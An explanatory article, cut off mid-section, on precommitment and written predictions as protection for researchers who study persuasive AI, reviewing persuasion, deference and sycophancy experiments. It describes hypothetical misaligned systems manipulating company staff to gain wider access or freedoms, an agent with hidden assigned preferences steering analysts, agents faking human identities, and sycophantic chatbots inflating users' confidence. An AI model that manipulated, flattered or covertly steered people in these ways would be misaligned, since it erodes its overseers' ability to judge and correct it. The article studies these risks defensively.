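# Precommitment and written predictions as protection for researchers who study persuasive AI

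## Why people who study persuasive AI need to protect their own judgment

Researchers who study artificial intelligence (AI) systems that can change people's minds can use precommitment and written predictions to protect their own judgment. Precommitment means taking a step now that limits or penalises one's own later choices. A written prediction is a dated statement of what a person expects to find, which lets them check later whether and why their view changed. Both methods are older than AI, but using them for this purpose is a recent proposal, aimed mainly at alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend.

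Most persuasive AI systems are large language models, programs that produce text in reply to text. There has been good evidence for some time that they can persuade people. Clark (2025), in the AI research newsletter *Import AI 414*, described an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet outdid human persuaders at leading people to both correct and false answers. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, ran three experiments in which participants talked with one of 19 models. The institute's staff told the models to argue for one of 707 positions, using one of eight rhetorical strategies such as storytelling or plain information, and measured how far participants' opinions afterwards differed from those of a control group. Researchers who study a model are in an odder position than these participants, who discussed outside issues with it, because the researchers have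 to form opinions about the model itself.

### Who comes into contact with these systems

Contact means any period in which a researcher reads the output of the system under study or converses with it. Reading counts because it makes up so much of the work. In the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), evaluators had models play research assistants inside a leading AI company and looked for signs that they were sabotaging safety research. Other language models did the first grading, but these graders were hard to tune because the evaluators found no confirmed sabotage. The evaluators therefore relied on people reading the transcripts by hand. Such readers have to decide whether poor work was a mistake or deliberate, and the model's own explanation may be part of what they read.

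Red-teamers, who attack a system to find its faults, often spend longer in direct conversation with it. Other researchers interview models about their motives, or about whether they have experiences that matter morally. Much of their evidence is the model's own words, and there is no agreed instrument for checking them. Some analysts use one model to grade or summarise the behaviour of another. They may never talk to the system they are studying, but they rely on a second system's account of it.

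*Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues, 2025) considers an even wider group of targets. It examines a misaligned system, one that pursues goals contrary to those of its developers or users, operating inside the company that built it. Staff at every level would talk to the system, and staff still make the final decisions, so the system could benefit from influencing any of them.

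### An object of study that can answer objections

Bacteria and rock samples can mislead scientists, but a persuasive AI can also argue with the researchers who study it. The closest precedents are ethnographers, psychiatrists and interrogators, whose subjects have always talked back. The important differences are that a language model replies at once to the researcher's particular objection, at whatever length the researcher will tolerate, and draws on much the same literature the objection came from.

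When a researcher thinks of a reason to doubt a claim in a book, the doubt survives because nothing answers it. In a conversation with an AI, the researcher types the doubt and gets a fluent reply. If the researcher can't think of a rejoinder, this feels like having lost the argument. It should not count for much, because a system that can produce a plausible answer to almost any objection will produce one whether or not the objection was sound.

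Asking the system for the other side may not help. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, a 2026 forum post, describes a hypothetical politician who asks a trusted AI adviser for the evidence against a claim it has made and receives only the weakest counterarguments. The adviser could do this without saying anything false. The post is a thought experiment about a bad case, set in government and involving a system that is trying hard to deceive. But the same weakness is present whenever one source supplies both the argument and the rebuttal.

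The text these researchers study is both data about the model and an argument addressed to them. They cannot skip the persuasive passages, because those may be the ones that most need study.

### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion means changing what someone believes or does by communicating with them, whether fairly or unfairly. Manipulation is persuasion that works by misleading people or exploiting their weaknesses instead of giving them good reasons. A model that corrects a researcher's error by pointing to a bug in the code has persuaded the researcher without manipulating them.

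Dassanayake and colleagues instead define a manipulation attack as an attempt by a misaligned system to sway employees towards outcomes that suit the system and harm the employee or the company. They count bribery, blackmail and deception as manipulation, whether the deception involves making false statements or leaving out contrary evidence. They also include what they call rational persuasion, which appeals to reasons that are valid, or at least look valid. Under this definition, even a good argument is manipulative if the system uses it for that purpose.

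The narrower definition is more useful for everyday purposes, but the broader one raises a difficulty, because a researcher in the middle of a conversation can inspect the argument but not the purpose behind it. A defence that starts only when someone spots foul play would therefore miss cases where a selective but accurate argument persuades the researcher.

### Three ways judgment can fail

The most familiar danger is that the system argues a researcher into a false belief. Dassanayake and colleagues give an example directly relevant to people who interview models. A system convinces an employee that it is a moral patient, meaning a being whose interests count morally, and that its moral status requires freedoms that current safety measures deny it. The employee then campaigns for it in good faith. The example is hard because the authors do not say whether such claims about AI welfare are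 true. The employee may have learned something true or been talked into something false, and the two experiences could feel exactly the same to them.

Overconfidence is a different problem, because the belief may well be correct. A researcher brings a view to the system, the system agrees, and the researcher treats the agreement as confirmation. Sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy, makes that agreement weak evidence. In an invented example, a researcher is 60% sure that a model is hiding an ability. A colleague agrees, and would have done so 80% of the time if the claim were true and 20% of the time if it were false. The likelihood ratio, which is the first figure divided by the second, is 4, so the researcher's confidence should rise to about 86%. Now suppose an AI assistant agrees instead, but would have done so 95% of the time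 if the claim were true and 90% of the time if it were false. The ratio is barely above 1, so confidence should rise only to about 61%. A researcher who updates as if the colleague had agreed will probably stop checking too soon.

The third failure is unnoticed deference, in which a researcher adopts the system's position without independent grounds and does not realize it. Deference itself is not wrong. *The problem of graceful deference*, another forum post, treats the person who has worked everything out first-hand as a fiction, and asks how to rely on others without damaging a group's ability to think. A researcher who writes "I took the assistant's choice of statistical test and did not check it" has deferred openly, so a colleague can check the choice. The failure occurs when the researcher has deferred in the same way but sincerely reports having made the choice alone.

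AI agents can influence experts' judgment. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin) reports a randomised trial in which professional analysts sided with their AI agent on 86% of analytical decisions, although a coin flip had set the agent's preference. Only 15% of the analysts mentioned the agent when they explained their choices. These results cast doubt on the usual assumption, described in Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) on the same trial, that experts who hand work to an agent still make the decisions that matter. Both options were defensible each time, so siding with the agent did not mean believing something false. The trial does not show whether the analysts were persuaded or simply went along, which suggests that persuasion and deference are hard to tell apart in practice.

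Experience does not seem to make people better at noticing such influence. The Transmitter, a neuroscience publication, describes an experiment in which researchers altered the asking prices on property listings. Estate agents relied on the altered prices as heavily as students did but, unlike the students, largely did not admit it.

Any of these failures can build up slowly as drift, a gradual change of belief that the person does not notice or cannot trace to good reasons. Dassanayake and colleagues describe how drift might spread through a team. In their scenario, an AI system used for safety research earns trust through useful work, then presents each request for wider access as a way to speed up that research. No single conversation would look alarming, but colleagues who once hesitated eventually become the system's advocates.

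### Two borrowed remedies

Drift is hard to detect from memory, because people tend to remember their past opinions as closer to their present ones than they were. Other sciences have addressed a version of this problem with pre-registration, which means recording predictions or an analysis plan where they cannot be altered, before seeing the results. Medicine was the first to adopt it on a large scale. Sponsors of drug trials could look at the outcomes and publish only the flattering ones, so public registries opened, and from 2005 leading medical journals refused to publish new trials that had not been registered in advance. Psychologists adopted it in the 2010s, after a series of well-known findings failed to hold up when others repeated the experiments. Pre-registration restrains cheats, but it is at least as useful to honest researchers, who can talk themselves into the analysis that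 gives the answer they prefer.

Registering an analysis plan only works if it is done before the study begins, because the purpose is to spare readers from having to trust that the data didn't shape the plan. *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German report on the Anthropic trial, notes that the researchers registered their plan after the first 17 participants had begun. This need not have biased anything, but readers now have to trust that nothing in those early sessions influenced the plan.

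Precommitment is an older idea. In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He plugs his crew's ears with wax and has them tie him to the mast, with orders to ignore him if he begs for release. The economist Thomas Schelling showed in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a negotiator can gain by giving up options, and he later wrote about people who bind themselves against their own future cravings. In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), the social theorist Jon Elster studied how people who expect their reason to fail can prepare for it.

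The researcher's position is much like that of Ulysses. He hears the song, just as someone who studies persuasion has to read persuasive text, while the men at the oars never hear it. But Ulysses knows beforehand that the Sirens are dangerous, whereas the researcher does not know whether the model is wrong. A precommitment that stops a bad argument from persuading the researcher will also stop a good one. In Clark's example, the model that led people to false answers also led them to true ones.

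The combined practice starts with a belief record, a dated statement written before contact of what the researcher believes, how confidently, and what would change their mind. The researcher also sets some limits on what they will do based on a conversation alone. After contact, they compare their views with the record, preferably alongside a colleague whose job is to look for faults. No trial has tested the whole practice on alignment researchers, and the evidence for its parts comes from other people in other settings.

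### Where the proposals came from, and the first doubts

The idea of protecting researchers from the systems they study developed largely on online AI safety forums. In 2025, people posting there urged readers to talk directly with chatbots less, arguing that a skilled talker gains influence over people who spend time with it, and that a misaligned system would have reason to target those who might shut it down. Others drafted rules for AI companies, including limits on session length and on who may talk to a new model.

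In *Cognitive security as an AI safety cause area* (May 2026), the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt defines cognitive security as people's ability to keep control over their beliefs and actions. Steinhardt wants it to become a field of AI safety, with long-term studies of users and independent testing of models. One case Steinhardt cites is an employee of the engineering firm Arup who wired 25.6 million dollars to fraudsters after a video call with faked colleagues. The case shows that an ordinary professional can be fooled, but it is weak evidence about persuasive AI because human criminals planned the deception and used AI to supply the faces.

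Replies to these posts raised several doubts, most often about the delusions that some users had developed after long chatbot conversations. Commenters pointed out that a deliberate attack isn't needed to explain these delusions. A system that matches its user's mood and says what the user wants to hear will sometimes go along with a strange idea and make it stranger. The harm is then accidental, and a researcher who mainly uses AI for code has little reason to feel targeted.

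This seems right as a correction to the more lurid posts. Later events complicate it a little. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, reports that agents under security testing at AISI created fake human identities and used them to deceive people. But the case for precautions doesn't depend on hostile intent. A system built to please will produce unearned confidence without planning to. The analysts in the Anthropic trial followed the agents even though, as Cornelißen notes, the agents had instructions to stay honest and to change their position if the data clearly contradicted it.

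Other sceptics doubted that AI would out-persuade people any time soon. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, a post which argues that the heads of AI companies would be the first and most obvious targets, drew the reply that machines should overtake people later in persuasion than in mathematics, because evolution has spent a very long time honing human persuasion but not mathematics. The experiment in Clark's newsletter is already evidence against this, at least for conversations about factual questions. When someone mentioned AI's success on a forum where people invite others to change their views, a commenter answered that its users expect careful analogies and well-researched arguments, which is different from raw persuasive power. That may be true, but it should not reassure researchers, who pride themselves on changing their minds in response to such arguments.

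A more philosophical reply to Steinhardt questioned whether people ever controlled their beliefs. Teachers, friends and advertisers all shape them. If people never had that control, freedom from influence is the wrong goal, and researchers can at most hope to know where their beliefs came from and to have some say over what they expose themselves to. A belief record suits this more modest goal fairly well.

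Precautions also take time. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* concedes that people who distrust a very capable adviser will work more slowly than those who trust it, and may lose out to them. Whether the protection is worth the delay depends on how well it works, which is difficult to test because it is hard to justify exposing volunteers to a system that might leave them deluded. One suggestion from the forums was to train a stronger language model to steer a weaker one standing in for the human, but its proposer expected the stronger model to exploit quirks of the weaker one that people do not share.

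## How often experts adopt an AI system's position

How much protection a researcher needs depends on how easily an AI system would sway them without it. The trial by Herdağdelen and colleagues is the most relevant evidence because its participants were professionals doing technical work with an AI agent. Studies of persuasive conversation are much larger, but most involve members of the public discussing politics.

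### The coin-flip trial

The researchers recruited 61 data analysts who had passed a test in causal inference, the part of statistics that deals with whether one thing causes another. Fifty worked with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, and 11 chose to work without AI. According to 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial, 90% of the fifty rated themselves proficient or expert. Those ratings may be generous, since Cornelißen notes that just under a third had at most two years' experience in analysis.

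The task concerned Greenfields, a fictional farming cooperative. About 40% of its members had signed up for a paid advisory service, and the board wanted to know whether to extend the service to everyone or close it. The service was worth extending if it raised productivity by about 3 to 4%, but the board had not defined productivity. The analysts had to make four decisions to produce an estimate, and each could change the result by several percentage points.

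| Decision | The two options | Analysts who went with the agent |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Crop yield per hectare, or yield for each unit of operating cost | 92% |
| How to weight the farms | All equally, or larger producers more heavily | 90% |
| How to compare them | Changes before and after joining, or a direct comparison adjusted for other differences | 82% |
| Which farms to cover | Only those enrolled, or the whole membership | 81% |

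For each analyst and each decision, a coin flip set which option the agent favoured. The agent had hidden instructions to treat that option as its own view, raise it when the analysis reached that decision, and make the strongest honest case for it. A fifth coin flip set whether the agent favoured extending or closing the service.

Chance alone would give 50% agreement across the four decisions. The actual figure of 86% somewhat overstates the agent's effect, because some analysts would have chosen the favoured option anyway. To remove those cases, the researchers took the share of analysts who chose an option when the agent favoured it and subtracted the share who chose it when the agent favoured the alternative. The difference was 72 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 60 to 83. Put roughly, the coin flip settled 72 decisions in every 100. The analysts settled the other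 28 for themselves and happened to agree with the agent on half of them, which brings the total back to 86. (This assumes that nobody chose an option just to defy the agent.)

Analysts who stated a preference before the agent gave its own switched 60% of the time when the agent argued for the other option, compared with 6% when it agreed with them. There were only 38 cases of an early preference, and the agent presumably disagreed in about half of them, so the 60% figure is based on around 20 decisions. One of these analysts had spent more than 40 minutes reading the background material and writing a detailed plan. The agent wrote the code, then argued for a different choice on two of the four decisions, and the analyst typed "Okay, let use you recomendation". A written plan evidently doesn't protect everyone, although one case can't show whether it helps on average.

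Cornelißen reports that the agent gave its position first in 77% of decisions, so the analyst usually had no stated view to overturn. In 39%, the analyst neither took a side nor asked about alternatives. Cornelißen compares this to anchoring, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974. People's judgments tend to stay close to the first figure or proposal they meet. An analyst who has no opinion yet and hears a competent case for one option may never consider the other.

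The agent had a weaker direct effect on the final recommendation. When it favoured extending the service, 54% of analysts recommended doing so, compared with 36% when it opposed the extension. The estimated effect was 17 points, with a p-value of 0.069. If the agent's preference had made no difference, a gap at least this large would turn up about 7% of the time, just over the usual 5% cutoff. Fifty people are too few to rule out a moderate effect, so this result is better read as uncertain than as reassuring.

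The direct effect might also be small because the board's threshold more or less determined the recommendation once an analyst had an estimate, and the agent had already influenced that estimate. In an analysis they had not planned, the researchers predicted each analyst's recommendation from the coin flips alone. They got 82% of the extend-or-close recommendations right, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common answer. A researcher who lets an agent choose the metric and the comparison group may therefore keep very little control over the conclusion, even if they insist on writing it personally.

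### What the analysts noticed

After the task, the analysts answered a survey without access to their conversations with the agent. They remembered most of their decisions correctly. But when they explained their reasons, 77% repeated arguments the agent had made, some almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Just over half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

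The survey question partly excuses the missing acknowledgements. It asked analysts why they had chosen one option over the other, and someone who has heard a good argument can honestly give it as their reason without naming its source. Still, a colleague reading those answers could not tell that a coin flip had influenced them. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, a data scientist's commentary on the trial, concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence.

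Analysts who followed the agent on all four decisions were about as confident in the recommendation as those who departed from it at least once. On a scale from 0 (no better than a coin flip) to 100 (they would stake their professional reputation on it), the first group averaged 71 and the second 73. Wright (2026), in *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds*, reports that six analysts worked out that the study was about AI's influence on people. None of them suspected that the agent's preferences were random.

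IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), another Chinese news report, says that the effect did not reliably change with research experience, self-rated expertise, education or trust in AI. The trial was small and could easily have missed a modest benefit from experience, but the result suggests that researchers shouldn't count on experience to protect them.

### How far the trial carries over

The researchers invented both the cooperative and its data, and they tested only one task. The analysts knew the statistical methods but nothing about this kind of farming. Wright suggests that experienced farmers might have been less willing to take the agent's advice. This seems plausible, and it might also apply to alignment researchers, who work in their own field. But a new model's behaviour is new to everyone, and researchers often have to choose how to measure something that nobody has measured before. They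 may have no more settled a view on that than the analysts had on crop yields.

The researchers also told the agent to favor certain options. An ordinary agent has no such instructions but still has preferences. When the researchers ran the agent with no assigned preferences, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. That figure doesn't measure how hard the agent would push for those options, but such consistency creates a problem that randomly assigned preferences would not. Many teams using the same model could reach the same answer and mistake their agreement for independent confirmation. IT之家 reports that the researchers raised this as a danger for AI safety reviews in particular.

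The late registration of the analysis plan matters most for borderline results, such as the one on the final recommendation. It matters less for an effect of 72 points, which is hard to produce by adjusting an analysis plan.

The results are hard to interpret because both options were always defensible. An analyst who followed the agent lost no accuracy and saved some effort, so following it was arguably reasonable. Alignment researchers often face questions with a right answer, such as whether a model sabotaged an experiment, and might resist more when the agent is wrong.

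The evidence on how often experts adopt an AI system's position is mixed. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026) describes a study in which 20 professionals talked aloud while using an agent to complete a data-science hiring test. People who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Those with more expertise were more inclined to break the problem down and examine the agent's output, even though they finished less as a result. Expertise therefore seems to help somewhat when there are errors to find, although the study was small.

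Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues in which AI advisers secretly aimed to promote a worse option. The 233 participants rated four options before and after taking advice on everyday matters such as buying a fitness tracker or dealing with criticism at work. The advisers with a hidden aim shifted preferences towards the worse options by up to 38 percentage points in financial decisions and 20 in emotional ones. Most participants still called these advisers helpful. Although the participants were not experts, the experiment shows that people can follow an AI system to a bad answer as well as to an equally good one.

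Even strong experts can do worse with an automated aid when the right answer is a matter of fact. The Transmitter cites a study of 50 professional mammogram readers, who looked for cancers with and without computer-aided detection, an older kind of software that made no arguments. The six most skilled readers became significantly worse at spotting difficult cancers when they used it.

A researcher who avoids AI to protect a few judgment calls may well make more mistakes elsewhere. Six of the 11 analysts who worked without the agent made serious errors in method or code, compared with three of the 50 who used it. Those who worked without it also took longer, with a median of 90 minutes rather than 65. The 11 had chosen to work alone, so they may have differed from the others in ways that explain part of the gap.

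### AI against skilled human persuaders

The best evidence on persuasion itself, as opposed to going along with an agent, comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). It reports four pre-registered experiments with 18,978 conversations in total. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a policy statement from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation with a human or AI persuader. The table shows the average shift towards the persuader's side, relative to a control group who chatted with an AI about something neutral.

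| Persuaders | Preparation | Shift (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | None | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Topics a week ahead | 6.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | About 3 hours of live practice | 7.2 |
| 56 elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | A further 8 hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 |
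| AI systems | Instructions to persuade with information | About 13 |

The debaters included four world champions, and the group had chosen the topics they expected to argue best. The coaching tool let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. When the researchers estimated each human persuader's effect separately, none exceeded the AI average.

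The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers limited it to roughly the debaters' pace and message length. Normally it answered in under a second with messages averaging 294 words, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. Under the limits, the AI did as well as the debaters, with a difference of 0.0 points and a confidence interval of about 1.7 either way. The limits did not make it harmless, because it was still as persuasive as some of the best human debaters in the world.

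Hackenburg and colleagues favour the explanation that a fast writer can make more claims. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, and the restricted one made about 12. Across the groups of persuaders, the average number of claims predicted persuasiveness very closely, and the average number of accurate claims predicted it less well. Participants were also poor judges of accuracy. Whether they felt their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what they heard was false.

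A researcher would probably check more carefully than a survey participant, but anyone can check only so much during a conversation. The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, so 37 claims would come to about one every 23 seconds. Knowing the subject helped only slightly. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. Even the better-informed participants were members of the public rather than specialists.

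When the researchers contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This should reassure a researcher who had one memorable conversation with an AI months ago, but it is less reassuring for someone who talks to the same system every week or has to decide right after a conversation whether a model is safe to release.

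### When the user pushes back

Researchers are supposed to challenge the systems they study, but most participants in persuasion experiments have no reason to. Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* reports a study of people who did challenge a model. In the study, 72 employees of the Boston Consulting Group used GPT-4 to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers logged all 4,339 prompts and classified the model's replies when the consultants questioned its answers.

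At first, GPT-4 responded to doubts with more statistics and information supporting its original conclusion. If a consultant pressed on, it apologised, flattered them and promised to be transparent, but kept the conclusion. When questioned further, it used a wider mix of appeals to its credibility, its logic and its rapport with the user. It did this even when its answer was wrong. Steven Randazzo, a co-author of the study, thinks some users are persuaded and others are worn down.

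The study is best read as a record of how one old model, GPT-4 from 2023, behaved. The opposite fault, sycophancy, is at least as well known. Walsh describes the model's tactics in detail but not how often the consultants gave in, so there is no rate to compare with the 60% switching in the Anthropic trial. It is also hard for an outsider to tell what a good reply would have been, because a model should defend a correct answer, and it may produce more figures on request whether its answer is correct or not.

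The study casts doubt on sceptical questioning of the model, which researchers might consider a rigorous way to test its claims. Someone who gets detailed answers to five sceptical questions will usually feel that they have tested the claim, but they may mostly have given the model five more chances to persuade them.

### Covert argument over eight weeks

In a large field experiment, months of chatbot use had little effect on people's political views, even when the chatbot secretly argued against them. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built their own chatbot platform and recruited 3,160 people to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, which gave people time to come to trust the chatbot, the researchers randomly assigned some participants to a version that secretly argued against their views on universal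 basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone. It did this for eight weeks, but only when the subject could come up without arousing suspicion.

Covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. Some of the people who had used the unmodified chatbot then had a single conversation in which it argued openly about basic income. That conversation moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, roughly ten times as much.

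The two treatments differed in how much argument people received and how recently, as well as in whether it was hidden, so the results don't show that open arguments matter and hidden motives don't. The covert chatbot had to wait for an opening, and someone who mostly asks about recipes provides few. The open conversation was entirely about basic income, and the researchers measured its effect as part of the same final survey, before it had time to fade.

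The agent in the Anthropic trial and the advisers in Sabour's experiment also concealed something, yet they had large effects. Like the open conversation, they addressed the question the person was trying to answer. A chatbot that slips in occasional remarks about AI policy while fixing a researcher's code is probably a minor worry. It could influence the researcher much more if it were helping them decide whether an experiment had worked, whether or not it had an agenda.

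### Laboratory results and the wider world

Several writers doubt that persuasion experiments tell us much about what AI systems can do outside them. Linch (2026) makes this argument in the most detail, in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought. Linch accepts that AI beats professionals in experiments like those of Hackenburg and colleagues but considers the set-ups contrived. If persuasion is defined broadly, to include building relationships and shaping what a whole society finds appealing, Linch's best guess is that current systems fall between a typical person and a typical professional. Linch's main reason is that AI persuasion seems to have had much less effect on the world than a tireless expert persuader should have had.

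In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) makes the same point more strongly. Every political campaign and intelligence agency has access to these models, so if the models were superhuman persuaders, we should be able to see the results, but Tadepalli finds no evidence of them. Simon (2026), who studies AI's effects on society at Oxford, likewise argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that the ability to persuade may be hard to turn into real influence.

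Linch also thinks one of the most striking results is overstated. In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence on average, and the AI raised them by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. But participants had only £1 to give, and people may be much harder to persuade when the sum is large enough to hurt. The criticism seems fair, though the canvassers worked under the same £1 limit, so it bears more on the size of the effect than on whether the AI outperformed them.

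Experiments can also understate how persuasive AI can be, because researchers usually have to forbid lying. Linch compares two tests of GPT-4o's arguments, both based on a forum where users invite others to change their minds. In OpenAI's test, paid raters placed the model around the 78th percentile of human writers. Researchers in Zurich then secretly released it on the forum itself, where it reached about the 98th percentile. Its accounts invented personal histories, with one claiming to be a rape victim and another a trauma counsellor. Linch regards the Zurich study as unethical but more realistic, since a system trying to do harm would not follow research ethics either.

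Much of the reason persuasion has trouble getting out of the laboratory is that people are hard to reach and don't pay attention. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that it is difficult to get anyone to spend 14 minutes in a serious text conversation outside a paid study. Alignment researchers who interview or test a model do this all day, and they are paid for it. The absence of mass persuasion is good evidence that a campaign can't easily change voters' minds with a chatbot, but it is much weaker evidence that a model can't change the mind of someone who reads everything it writes.

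Researchers do have other obstacles to being persuaded, including colleagues who disagree with them, data that can contradict the model, and careers that depend on being right. Most also start with firmer views than survey participants, who may never have considered the policy they are asked about. Knowing that they are dealing with an AI is unlikely to help researchers much, because studies have not found that labelling messages as AI-generated makes them less persuasive.

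### Judging one's own exposure

A researcher who does analysis with an agent is closest to the analysts in the Anthropic trial. They can go through the logs of a finished project, list the points where two competent people might have chosen differently, and check who proposed an answer first. In the trial, the agent did so in 77% of cases. The researcher can also count how often they asked for arguments for the other option. If they rarely did, feeling that they made the decisions themselves is weak evidence that they did, since most of the analysts in the trial felt the same way.

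People who mainly read transcripts are probably less exposed to persuasion, because a transcript cannot respond to their doubts. Tadepalli cites a review of seven earlier studies, in which much of the variation in AI's persuasiveness depended on the model, the topic and whether the AI was holding a conversation or writing a single message. But a reader who asks an AI system to summarise or grade the transcript is in a position much like the analysts', because they see a plausible answer before forming their own.

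Like the consultants, red-teamers have long conversations with the model and raise many objections, but they also look for faults and expect it to misbehave. Nobody knows how much that protects them. The studies are least informative about researchers who interview a model about its own motives or experiences. Participants discussed farms, government policies, clothing brands and fitness trackers, which they could in principle research without the AI's help. None of them had to judge the system they were talking to while relying largely on what it told them.

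## When the system agrees: sycophancy and rising confidence

Most persuasion experiments measure how far people move towards a view they didn't hold at the start. When a system agrees with a researcher, their position stays the same and only their confidence grows, so the change is easy to miss. That extra confidence is likely to harm their later work. A researcher who is 70% sure will usually run the experiment that could prove them wrong, while one who is 95% sure may decide it isn't worth a week's work. Nobody seems to have measured how often researchers drop tests for this reason, but several experiments have measured the rise in confidence.

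### How training rewards agreement

Developers usually finish training a language model with human feedback. People compare pairs of answers and pick the better one, and a second program, the reward model, learns to predict their picks. The developers then adjust the language model so that its answers score highly with the reward model. If the people comparing answers prefer ones that agree with them, the language model learns to give such answers. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* that this kind of training can favour answers that match the user's beliefs over truthful ones.

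In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) looked for this effect in open models whose developers publish a copy after each stage of training. One test was to write "I've settled on Luna" before asking whether Luna was the better name for a cat. In OLMo 3.1 32B, such statements raised agreement by 19 percentage points before the stage that trains on preferred and rejected answers, and by 42 points after it. The questions had no correct answers, so the result shows that the model became readier to agree, but not that it became readier to say false things.

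### What agreement does to people

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, ran three experiments with 3,285 people, covering four political topics and four language models. Short conversations with a chatbot that the researchers had told to agree made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and conversations with one told to disagree did the opposite. People considered the agreeable chatbot unbiased and the disagreeable one highly biased. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, note that the standard models in these experiments had no effect on political attitudes.

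Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied advice about personal conflicts. In their most realistic experiment, 800 people each spent eight turns telling a chatbot about a real quarrel, and the chatbot either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. On a seven-point scale, people who got the endorsing version rated themselves about one point more in the right and about half a point less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more. The experiment had no neutral version, so disapproval may have caused some of the gap by lowering people's confidence.

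The same researchers found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. After a letter in *Science* questioned their methods, they conceded in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* that any single human baseline is imperfect, since people use AI as an adviser, an editor and an assistant. This weakens the 49% figure but not the experiments, which compared randomly assigned groups. The models rarely told users outright that they were right. According to Stanford University (2026), they tended to put their agreement in neutral, academic language, which is presumably how a researcher would expect a careful answer to sound.

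The experiment closest to research itself is in Batista and Griffiths (2026), *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, which begins with a mathematical argument. Suppose people have seen some data, d₀, and each tells a chatbot a guess, h\*, drawn from their current beliefs, p(h|d₀). An unbiased chatbot takes its next example from the world, while a sycophantic one takes it from p(d|h\*), the examples that would turn up if the guess were true. The users don't know this and update by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence. The rule divides by the overall probability of the example, which here is how often the chatbot produces it, so the two cancel. Averaged over all the users, belief in each hypothesis stays at p(h|d₀), so as a group they have learned nothing. But each user keeps seeing examples that fit their own guess and grows surer of it,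 even without being biased or careless.

To test this, Batista and Griffiths adapted a task that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. The 557 participants saw the numbers 2-4-6, guessed the rule behind them and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. A chatbot based on GPT-5.1 then showed them another sequence, and they guessed again, for three rounds in all. The rule was that all the numbers were even, but it is easy to guess something narrower, such as "goes up by 2".

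| How the chatbot chose new sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence (points) |
|---|---|---|
| At random from even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Under instructions to contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Under instructions to fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| With no instructions about choosing | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The unmodified chatbot did about as badly as the one instructed to confirm whatever people thought. Most people who saw random sequences also failed to find the rule, but they lost confidence in their wrong answers. The gap between the contradicting and fitting versions (14.1% against 8.4%) could be chance. The difference in confidence is also less certain because 16% of the random group gave no final confidence rating, compared with 2% of the group whose sequences fitted their guesses.

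A fifth version was instructed to praise participants but was given no instructions about which sequences to show, and 11.8% of its users found the rule. Praise therefore doesn't seem to have caused the harm. Rathje and colleagues similarly found that one-sided facts drove the change in attitudes, while validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. Telling an assistant to be blunt and skip the compliments may therefore do little to protect a researcher.

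### How an ideal reasoner can spiral

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates a long conversation about a question with two possible answers. The user starts by giving each answer a 50% probability. Each round of the conversation has four steps.

1. The user states an opinion, choosing each answer as often as they currently believe it. A user who is 70% sure of an answer gives it 70% of the time.
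2. The chatbot privately receives two pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of favouring the true answer.
3. The chatbot reports one piece. If it is being impartial, it picks at random. If it is being sycophantic, it reports whatever will most strengthen the opinion the user has just stated, and may make it up.
4. The user updates by Bayes' rule, assuming that the chatbot is impartial.

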